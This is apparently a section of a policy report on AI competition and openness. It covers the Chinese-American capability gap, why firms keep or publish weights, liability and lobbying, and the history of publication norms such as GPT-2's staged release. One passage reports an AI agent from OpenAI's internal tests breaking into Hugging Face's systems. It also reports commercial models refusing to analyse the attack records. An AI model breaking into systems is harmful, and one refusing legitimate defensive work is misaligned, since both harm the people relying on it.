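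Other evidence suggests the lag is shrinking. In October Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by only 3% on LiveBench, a public set of tests, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the scores as 81.1 and 83.4. A percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly the leaders gain points, and scores bunch together as a test gets too easy. Only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese. Still, DeepSeek may be hurt less than Moonshot by losing foreign data centres, since it has been working with Huawei on Chinese-made systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

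A lag of nine months is therefore plausible for some developers in 2027, but nobody had measured one that long by the end of November 2026. The estimated lag in hacking was four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and six to seven months for GLM-5.3, but AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the increase may not reflect a real change.

All these measurements also assume that the leaders keep advancing, but a policy of restraint would slow them. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed. Part of China's progress comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers, and some of that would slow too. The rest comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and would continue. How fast followers would close the gap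 depends on the size of each part, and Anthropic and Moonshot disagree about those sizes.

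## When does profit keep a model closed, and when does it spread it?

When a company catches up with the leading developers, one more developer has the capability. If the company then publishes its model's weights, everyone with enough chips has the capability too. Whether to publish is largely a business decision that depends on what else the company has to sell.

### Why companies keep their weights

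Anthropic described its business to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its first public sale of shares. The company gets "substantially all" of its revenue from its AI tools, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, and has no advertising business like Google's or cloud business like Microsoft's. If anyone could download Claude, other companies could sell it without having paid to train it, and Anthropic would have to compete with them on price for its only product.

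Anthropic has also promised at least $417 billion since late 2025 for rented chips and servers. Hürriyet Daily News puts this at nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026, but sales have grown since. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports third-quarter sales of $16.8 billion, and at that rate the total equals about six years of sales. Most of the $141 billion that investors had put in by the end of June was still unspent, so Anthropic needs sales much more to pay for future computing than to recover past losses.

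These bills are also a reason to sell a closed model as widely as possible. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's infrastructure costs are mostly fixed, while its revenue depends on how much customers use. An idle chip therefore costs the company money. Google and Amazon, which own shares in Anthropic and rent it computing power, also resell its models. Keeping a model closed thus limits who has the weights much more than who uses the model. Anthropic also told investors that it checks customers' identity better in some sales channels than in others.

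Companies also keep models closed to protect trade secrets. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy proposal from a conservative think tank, notes that the leading American laboratories don't release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Lost sales alone would not easily explain this, since more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If rivals could learn nothing from a two-year-old model, the company would lose fairly little revenue by giving it away.

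A company may also fear lawsuits and bad publicity over misuse that it could no longer stop once outsiders had the model's weights. Safety and profit are then both reasons to keep the model closed, so the company's real motive is hard to identify. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists what a seller gains from controlled access: subscriptions, data about use, dependent customers and power over the products those customers build. The seller gets these benefits even if the restriction makes nobody safer.

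### Why companies give weights away

A company that enters the market late has fewer sales to lose. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and had little foreign business when it released R1 in January 2025, under a licence that allows almost any use. Free weights gave developers abroad a reason to try a model from a company they had barely heard of. Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to February 2026, and American ones made up 36.5%, according to Hugging Face figures cited by the Manhattan Institute.

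Free weights also undercut rivals' prices. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The low price hurts rivals that sell similar closed models, but also limits what the open model's developer can charge.

Moonshot has found partial ways around this problem. It opened paid access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, so it was the only seller during that time. It recommends at least 64 high-end chips to run the model, so most users still have to pay someone to host it. InvestorPlace's *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions because it was running out of chips, so it probably would have had to turn away some of the customers who went to other hosts. Popularity also helps a company attract investors, and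 Kiến Thức's *Model AI Kimi K3 khiến ngành chip toàn cầu chao đảo* says that Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion.

An incident at Hugging Face in July showed why some customers want a model's weights. An AI agent, later traced to OpenAI's internal tests, broke into the company's systems. When staff asked commercial models to analyse the records of the attack, the models refused because their safeguards treated the material as an attack in progress. The staff finished the job with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers, which also kept the records private. Z.ai may have earned nothing directly from this, but it was persuasive advertising for the company's model.

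Other companies profit from selling what is needed to run a model. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more people run AI, whoever made it. An interviewer in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* mentions reports that Nvidia is developing open models to compete directly with Anthropic. The analyst being interviewed says that Nvidia also backs debt that OpenAI uses to build data centres full of Nvidia chips. Cloud companies can similarly profit from both open and closed models by renting out the machines that run them.

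Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and for several years it released the weights of its best models, the Llama series. It reported that developers could run the largest Llama 3.1 model on their own machines for about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and acknowledged that it benefited when many people built on Llama. But in April 2026 Meta replaced Llama 4 as its leading model with Muse Spark, which is closed. In August it released a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. OpenAI and Google also keep their leading models closed and release smaller open ones. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in 2025, runs on a single data-centre chip.

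Mixing open and closed models makes commercial sense because a small free model attracts developers and takes business from rivals without giving away the product that customers pay most for. Chinese AI companies may also keep their strongest models closed as they approach the frontier and have more to sell. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of some of its Qwen models. Moonshot is evidence against this trend, because it released the weights of K3 when the model ranked third in the world.

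### How much of the harm does the company bear?

In Commey's formula, *U* = *π* − *χJ*, a company chooses the way of releasing its model that gives the highest *U*. Here *π* is the company's profit from the release, *J* is the expected harm to everyone, with later harm counting for less, and *χ* is the share of that harm the company bears, for instance by paying damages or losing customers.

Suppose wide release earns a company 10 and causes harm of 40, while narrow release earns 7 and causes harm of 10. Wide release is then more profitable only if the company bears less than a tenth of the harm it causes.

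| Share of harm the company bears | Wide release | Narrow release | Best choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | Wide |
| 5% | 8 | 6.5 | Wide |
| 10% | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 20% | 2 | 5 | Narrow |
| 80% | −22 | −1 | No release |

Narrow release costs the company 3 in profit and avoids harm of 30, so the company prefers it only if it bears more than 3 ÷ 30, or a tenth, of the harm. That may sound like an easy condition to meet, but several things can make it harder:

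- Substitutes. If most of the harm would happen anyway through other models, narrow release might avoid only 6 instead of 30. The company would then have to bear more than half of the harm.
- Delay. Commey's illustrative discount rate is 0.35 a year, at which harm two years away counts for about half. The threshold in the example would double to a fifth.
- Ability to pay. A company that can pay no more than 2 bears at most a twentieth of a harm of 40, whatever a court orders.

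A company like Anthropic earns more from selling access to a model than from publishing its weights, so it would sell access even if it bore none of the harm from publishing. The share of the harm a company bears matters more if it profits from openness, or if it is a closed developer deciding whether to sell a dangerous function to everyone or only to customers it has checked.

Making companies bear more of the harm can also lead them to restrict models too much, because they don't receive all the benefits of release. Suppose that wide release also helped outside users and defenders by 50, and narrow release by 5. Counting everything, wide release would have a net benefit of 20 and narrow release 2, but a company that bore a fifth of the harm would still choose narrow release. Commey describes how a company may restrict too much if it profits from restriction, or release too much if it profits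 from adoption.

### Courts, insurers and customers

Liability law has raised the share somewhat, mostly for companies with identifiable customers. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide after discussing methods with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, according to aggregoctt's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a repost of a press report. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed. The European Union dropped a planned directive on AI liability, but its revised product-liability rules, which apply from December 2026, cover software. They exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so some developers who give software away face less liability than those who sell it.

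A developer of open-weight models is also harder to sue in practice. The victim of a cyberattack would have to find out which model the attacker used, show that the original developer was responsible for a version somebody else had altered, and perhaps collect damages from a company in another country. The risk of being sued is therefore greatest for companies that sell access, which already have commercial reasons to keep their weights private.

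Insurers could make companies bear the cost of a distant risk now by charging higher premiums to those that take poor precautions. But insurers have been reluctant to offer broad cover. aggregoctt quotes a description of AI as "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". One fault in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once, whereas house fires mostly happen separately.

OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims, according to the same report. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports that Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe caused by its models. A company without insurance bears its own losses until it goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the rest. Nobody outside the company has a financial reason to inspect its precautions.

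Large customers also reward caution, but mainly caution that protects them. InvestorPlace says that American laboratories keep an advantage in security, customer support and regulated industries, and that a bank won't replace a proven system because of one test result. The same bank has little reason to pay extra for a model that can't help someone attack a hospital. Some customers want fewer controls, as Hugging Face did when the commercial models refused to help it.

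Reputational damage can also spread beyond the company that causes it. Anthropic warned that a serious incident with any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Competitors would therefore bear part of the commercial damage from an incident they didn't cause, which gives every developer a reason to want rules for the others.

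A company can also choose to give harm more weight than the law requires. Anthropic, like Inflection, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the people affected by the company's conduct as well as its shareholders. This allows restraint that an ordinary company might struggle to justify to shareholders, but it doesn't specify how much weight the directors must give those people's interests.

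### Do cheap copies slow the frontier?

Cheap open-weight models could in theory slow progress by making frontier models a bad investment. A leading developer can charge a high price only until followers offer a similar model, which they have recently done within about four to seven months. If customers switched immediately, the leader might never recover its costs, and investors might refuse to pay for the next model. But a leader under pressure might also spend more to release a better model sooner.

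Investors seemed to take the first possibility seriously when Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026. Mint's *China's moonshot AI adds to chip investors' worries* reports that an index of American-listed chip companies fell by 10% that week, its steepest weekly drop since April 2025. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) cites Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading company IG, who said IG's valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen by $314 billion.

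Kimi K3 was only one cause of the fall in chip shares. Mint reports that investors had been selling them for weeks because they doubted that AI profits could justify the prices. Many had bought with borrowed money, others were taking profits before company results, and some were moving into sectors such as energy and health care. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026) reports that technology shares also plunged after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, then recovered once American companies announced new investments.

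The companies that make and buy chips did not cut back after K3. Around the time of the sell-off, TSMC raised its investment plan for 2026 to $60–64 billion, and its supplier ASML raised its sales forecast. Amazon and Alphabet increased their spending plans the same month. Anthropic kept signing or amending contracts for computing power with Elon Musk's SpaceX until October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the value of these contracts at up to $120.5 billion.

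Moonshot's own shortage of chips helps explain why. An open-weight model can lower what developers charge and still increase demand for computing, because cheaper AI attracts more use. That is good for Nvidia and the cloud companies, but the benefit to companies that train frontier models is less clear, since their customers can now send easier work elsewhere. DoorDash, an American delivery company, uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for less demanding ones, according to InternetUA.

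The investment research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, from $17 to 50 cents. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by 20% in September. By then, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Anthropic's leading model.

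But customers have kept paying for the best models. On Vercel, a service that lets software developers choose among many models, open models processed more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so customers paid it, on average, at least about twice as much per unit of text as they paid for open models. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on tests fades in six to 12 months, and that the company's real protection is the lasting difficulty of switching for customers who have built its programming assistant, Claude Code, into their daily work.

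Anthropic's growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Hürriyet Daily News reports that investors' expectations of the company's value fell from $2 trillion in August to around $1.3 trillion. Cheap open models may have contributed, but so did competition from OpenAI. thezvi also blames several Anthropic models that customers disliked, and expects growth to pick up with a better model.

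By November 2026, open-weight models had reduced prices without visibly reducing frontier spending. The evidence covers only a few months, and many of the spending contracts run for years regardless of revenue. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks total spending on AI would hold up even after a 90% price cut, but only if use keeps growing as fast as it has. If it doesn't, companies that depend entirely on selling models are the most exposed. The International Monetary Fund fears that share prices could fall, debts could become unpayable and revenue could fall short, all at the same time.

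Such a crash would help contain new capabilities much more than existing ones. Developers would train fewer large models, so the frontier would advance more slowly and followers would have fewer advances to copy, but anyone who had already downloaded K3 could keep using it.

### Who lobbied for open weights?

K3 also started a political fight over whether the United States should restrict Chinese open-weight models, which American officials discussed doing. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on companies that stole American technology. The next day more than 200 start-ups, under the name Little Tech Association, wrote to the government to oppose a ban. They argued that it would weaken American start-ups and leave the largest AI companies with a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support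 open-weight AI*.

Two days later 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, published a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". By 27 July the list of signatories had grown to 77, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX but not Anthropic, according to IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026). The table shows what the main participants wanted and what they stood to gain.

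| Company or group | Public position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed at first | Sells chips for open and closed models |
| Microsoft | Signed at first | Sells access to open models through its cloud |
| Google | Signed later | Sells access to open models, makes the open Gemma series and sells closed models |
| Meta | Signed at first | Earns money from advertising; has a closed flagship and smaller open models |
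| Start-ups and their investors | Many signed one of the letters | Want cheap models and more choice of supplier |
| OpenAI | Signed later | Sells closed models; has released some smaller open ones |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells closed models and faces cheaper open competitors |

OpenAI's position is the least clear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the letter, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he had not taken part in any talks with the government about a ban, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. But The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. These accounts could both be true, since a company can support American open models and oppose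 Chinese ones, and Brockman was speaking only of himself.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. Open-weight developers would find these reviews harder to pass because they can't rely on safeguards that any user can remove. Amodei's critics can therefore point out that the rule would burden his cheapest competitors. It could still be a good rule, since the difficulty comes from a real difference in risk.

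The signatories admitted that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They mainly answered that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and Hugging Face's experience that month supported this argument. They asked for protections against "real and demonstrated harms" but did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before its developer should keep the weights. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, which benefits companies that want to learn from other developers' models.

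The first outcome favoured the open side. On 4 August, White House officials told the leading American developers that a new voluntary programme of government safety tests would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The administration was reportedly still considering bans on particular Chinese models.

The Manhattan Institute proposes that Congress give the leading laboratories the protection they want from antitrust law when they work together against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks. This would give closed developers an incentive to publish models that the market doesn't provide. But each model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and of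 little use to rivals who want to copy the most advanced models. The institute concedes that few models may meet all three conditions.

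## What does open AI research spread, and can it also restrain?

An AI developer can publish at least six different things, and each saves followers a different part of the work. A company may give away a model's weights but keep its training methods secret, or it may sell a closed model but publish a good deal about how it works.

| What the developer publishes | What it saves a follower | What the follower still needs | Who gains most |
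|---|---|---|---|
| An idea, or proof that something works | Time spent on dead ends | Everything else | Strong rivals |
| A detailed method | Much of the experimenting | Engineers, data and compute | Well-funded followers |
| Training code | Engineering work and the search for the right settings | Data and compute | Less experienced teams |
| Training data | Collecting, cleaning and checking it | A method and compute | Less experienced teams |
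| Weights | The whole cost of training | Chips to run the model | People who can't afford training |
| Evaluation results | Some testing, and guesswork about what is possible | Everything needed to build the model | Customers, regulators and defenders |

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain much of the last column with a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Publication matters most to these people. A new insight therefore helps strong research groups that had narrowly missed it. Code does more for weaker groups, because strong groups can write their own from the paper.

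*Beyond the Binary* points out that rebuilding a model from scratch takes the training code and data, not just the weights. Released weights therefore spread a fixed capability very effectively, but they are less help to a company that wants to build the next frontier model. Published methods are of little use to most people, but they help the few companies trying to keep up with the frontier.

### How others reproduced DeepSeek's reasoning method

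When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said the main technique was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It gave few other details. That December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) tried to infer a method without inside knowledge and proposed four parts: a good starting model, a way to reward progress, a search through possible solutions, and learning from the results.

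On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1, together with a paper on its method. The method was simpler than the outsiders' plan. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek first trained its base model on a few thousand worked examples and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also reported that it had tried a form of search and could not make it work at scale, which saved followers from repeating the failure.

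In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each question, say 16, and a program marks them. The training score *A* of each answer depends on how its reward *r* compares with the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the model gets four of the 16 right. Each right answer then scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

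According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and of an experimental version, six smaller models, and code for running them. But Zhang, Deng and colleagues note in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it did not release the training data or many of the settings.

The missing details cost followers some time. A team from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and two universities applied the published method to an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had reached 47% on a mathematics competition with the same starting model. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the team's first attempt reached only 30%, and that other groups had similar trouble. The team then found several faults:

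- Questions that the model always got right, or always got wrong, taught it nothing, because every answer in the group had the same reward. Replacing them with questions of mixed results raised the score from 42% to 50%.
- The program penalised answers that ran past the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound. Ignoring those answers raised the score from 30% to 36%.
- A standard safeguard stopped unlikely word fragments from becoming more likely quickly. A fragment with a 1% chance could rise only to 1.2% in one update, so the model stopped trying new approaches. Loosening the limit added two points.

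The team published its result on 17 March, eight weeks after R1, and reached 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek. It also released its code and 17,000 mathematics questions, so other teams could skip most of this work. *Rollout Cards* (2026) treats several of the fixes as default settings in training software and finds that three popular toolkits set them differently without warning the user. Researchers can easily omit such details from a paper without meaning to hide them.

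Eight weeks is short, but ByteDance is rich and has many skilled researchers, and its team reproduced only one stage of training, on a smaller model and only for mathematics. Hugging Face started *Open R1* to reproduce the entire process and still described it as a work in progress in May 2026. That is only weak evidence that reproduction is difficult, because few people need to rebuild a model they can download.

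Training on R1's answers worked much better than copying its method. The model mentioned earlier that scored 72.6% after training on R1's answers also had 32 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues report that two other teams that collected their own sets of R1's answers reached 72.7% and 73.0%, far above the 50% that ByteDance's team got from reinforcement learning. The small differences among the three higher scores mean little, because the competition has only 30 questions and only one of those two teams explicitly described removing test questions from its training data. But the large gap between those scores and ByteDance's suggests that R1's weights, which let anyone generate such answers, spread more ability than its paper did.

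### Bostrom on openness and the race

In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the world would be better off if developers shared their science and code. He thought it mostly would in the short term, because more people could use existing techniques at little extra cost. He was less sure that openness would speed up new research. Companies forced to share everything would expect less profit from an invention, so they might invest less. But they would still have a head start while rivals copied them, and good researchers prefer employers that let them publish.

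His main worry was the race to build AI that surpasses people. If everyone has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate the competitors, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose making a system safe takes six months of work that can only begin once the system is nearly finished. A developer with a year's lead can stop and do the work, but one with a month's lead would lose the lead by doing so. A safety measure that makes a system much slower creates the same problem. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

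The recent lags partly support this argument. Open-weight models are only about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of that lead. But the leaders' openness can't be the main reason the lag is so short, because they had already stopped publishing most of their methods.

Openness could also make the race less intense by reducing the advantage of winning it. Developers who expect to share the benefits even if someone else wins have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. But this only works if they trust the winner to share. Bostrom considers a developer that publishes freely while the stakes are low and stops when they rise. That would avoid much of the danger to safety, but rivals who know the developer can stop publishing have no reason to count on it to share the benefits.

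OpenAI has become less open about its research since it was founded. Elon Musk, one of its founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to let as many people as possible have AI, and Bostrom saw openness as part of the organisation's identity. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, training data or training compute, and cited competition and safety as the reasons.

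Bostrom was more favourable to partial openness. He thought developers should share safety methods as long as this didn't reveal too much else, and that being open about their goals would build trust. Openness about what a model can do gives governments time to prepare but may also spur competitors on.

### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a dangerous result helps the people who would misuse it more than the people who would defend against them. For both groups, they consider whether people would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. For defenders, they also ask how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to put in place everywhere.

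Many AI researchers had answered by analogy with software flaws. Computer security specialists usually tell a program's maker about a flaw, wait for a fix, and then publish. This often works well because attackers might easily have found the flaw themselves, programmers can usually fix it within weeks, the fix removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix to most users.

These conditions often don't hold in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete fix was to replace the whole system of locks, one building at a time. Nuclear technology is a more extreme case, since knowing how to design a centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

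Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI often resembles these cases because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that. A program might detect the fake voice, but using it widely could mean monitoring private calls and wrongly flagging many of them. Attackers who have a copy of a detector can also train their systems to evade it.

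Publication may also help defenders less than expected. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the defence often falls to large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers and might well have discovered the method themselves. They tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They count only the effects on deliberate misuse, so a result that makes misuse worse could still be worth publishing for its benefits to science or medicine.

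Some of the most worrying AI abilities now involve software flaws, so the conditions that favour disclosure apply again. But disclosure helps defenders only if repairs reach users before attacks do. In the Firefox experiment described earlier, GLM-5.3 built attacks from repairs that users had not yet received. If attackers can work this quickly, the practice of publishing after a fixed delay may have to change.

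Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead what rule the whole field should follow. This is a good answer to the circular reasoning in which every group publishes because it expects the others to. But a group that holds back achieves little if the others don't adopt the rule, which is roughly what OpenAI found in 2019.

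### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, often for several coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 OpenAI announced four sizes of the model but released only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of what followed.

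| Date in 2019 | Model released | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| February | Smallest | 124 million |
| May | Second | 355 million |
| August | Third | 774 million |
| November | Largest | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI had published the method, so outsiders knew what to build. During the delay it gave researchers at four universities access to larger models to study misuse, bias and ways of detecting machine-written text. It also watched public forums for signs that people were planning to misuse the model.

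Other groups reproduced the model well before November. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built a version and meant to publish it, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. According to *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington, and used about $50,000 of cloud computing that Google provided. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard texts they tried.

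The students wanted to show that withholding such models was futile, and they also argued that models like theirs were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Their success depended on code that the Grover team had published, which saved them much of the work. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt that year, describes a long struggle with undocumented faults in Google's chips and software, so even a public method can take an outsider months to get working.

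The delay kept a comparable model from the public for about six months, and OpenAI's own model for nine. OpenAI found people discussing misuse, but the discussion had declined by May, and by November there was hardly any sign of misuse happening. Solaiman and colleagues admit that skilled criminals and states would be harder to observe. The result is hard to interpret, because restraint may have prevented some harm, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Producing convincing messages still took a lot of human supervision.

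Commey notes that the episode became the standard example of using time as a policy tool, but OpenAI didn't repeat the whole process with its next model, GPT-3. It sold access to the model from 2020 and never released the weights. Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

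In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for further safety tests. It trained the model to do harmful tasks as a test, and released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable tests. Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense for one company, but each release also raises the level of danger that the next developer can treat as normal.

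### How much do companies still publish?

In 2017 Bostrom observed that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. The leading companies have since become much more secretive about how they train their best models. For example, DeepMind has held back some papers for six months, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their data, compute, models, risks and customers. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, perhaps partly because the index had added harder questions and several new companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed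 especially little about training data and compute.

Counts of papers can hide this change. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, to over 21,000. But a company can publish dozens of papers on side topics while keeping secret how it built its flagship model.

The organisations that publish the most about their models are now mostly not at the frontier. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases the weights, code and training data of its OLMo models, and Swiss universities did much the same with their Apertus model in 2025. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish detailed methods but usually not their data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls DeepSeek's R1 model "fully open-source", which overstates what the company released.

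OpenAI and Anthropic publish long reports on what their new models can do and how they behaved in safety tests. This is closer to what Bostrom recommended than full openness would be, since it informs outsiders about dangers without showing rivals how to build the models. But the companies choose most of the tests and which results to publish.

### Can openness hold developers back?

The strongest reason to think open research can also act as a restraint is that it allows outside scrutiny. Bostrom suspected that developers fool themselves more easily about how safe their models are than about how capable they are, because a model that can't do a task fails visibly, while an unsafe one may seem fine for a long time. Outside experts could correct these misjudgments. Shevlane and Dafoe add that openness about research projects helps the public hold laboratories to account.

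In response to peer reviewers, DeepSeek added information about training data and safety to its R1 paper, and *Nature* published the revised version in September 2025. By then, the weights had been publicly available for eight months, so the review could improve the record but not affect the release. Outside scrutiny can also make a model more capable. ByteDance's team found faults in DeepSeek's published method, and fixing them produced a model that was better at math.

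Sharing safety methods seems useful, because a company that can get a good safeguard for free has less reason to go without one. But some safety methods are also good for business. Training on human ratings began partly as research into making models do what people want, and it became one of the techniques that made chatbots popular. Bostrom's approval of sharing safety methods is therefore easier to accept for tests and descriptions of failures than for training techniques.

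Openness might also calm developers or governments who fear that a rival has a secret lead. There is little direct evidence of this in AI, and the Cold War gives mixed support. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a few, but the United States still built about a thousand new missiles. Openness can also reveal that a rival is closer than expected, as R1 did, which gives developers little reason to slow down.

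### Does secrecy slow followers?

Withholding details slows the spread of AI capabilities, but by less than developers might hope. OpenAI hid most of the details of o1, and DeepSeek matched it about four months later. Knowing that reinforcement learning worked was apparently enough for a strong team, perhaps one that was already trying something similar. DeepSeek also left out details, which delayed ByteDance's team by no more than eight weeks. The teams that followed GPT-2 had the method but not the weights, and they took six months.

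None of these cases shows how long the follower would have taken with full information, so secrecy may have caused only part of each delay. The cases also leave out followers who tried and failed, and those who never tried because they knew too little. *DAPO* mentions several groups that struggled to reproduce DeepSeek's results, and a less skilled team might have failed without the missing details.

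Secrecy probably protects a large collection of small details better than a single idea. An employee can explain an idea in a sentence, and a competitor can guess it from the product, but the hundreds of settings and failed experiments behind a frontier model are much harder to guess. A policy to slow followers would therefore slow them more by keeping code, data and failed experiments private than by censoring general ideas, though it would do nothing about weights that another developer releases.

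### Who could enforce limits on publication?

Journals and conferences have much less power over AI than physics editors had in 1940. Researchers put their papers online before or instead of submitting them, as DeepSeek and ByteDance's team both did, and they can distribute code or weights with a download link. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. It can reject a paper that handles this badly, but the paper may already be public by then.

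Conferences and journals are in a better position to demand disclosure than to limit it. Researchers want the prestige of an accepted paper, so reviewers can ask for code, data or safety tests in return, as *Nature*'s reviewers did with R1. But a company that cares more about its secrets than its reputation among scientists can choose not to submit.

Funders can attach conditions to grants, as NIH did to enforce its rules on recombinant DNA. Companies pay for most frontier AI themselves, so similar conditions would mainly affect universities, which can rarely afford to train the most dangerous models. The conditions could still matter for methods that need little compute, or for pathogen data that academic laboratories produce.

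*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board that would decide who gets early access to a model during a staged release. Auditors could then report unflattering results without fearing that the developer would cut them off. Developers would have to agree to the board, or a government would have to require it, and a rival that stayed outside could release its weights at any time.

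Companies set most of the limits on sharing AI research that work today. An employer can hold back a paper, restrict who sees the training code, and dismiss a researcher who publishes without permission. It can enforce these limits far more reliably than any journal could, but it has no reason to apply them to a result that is dangerous to others but harmless to its business.

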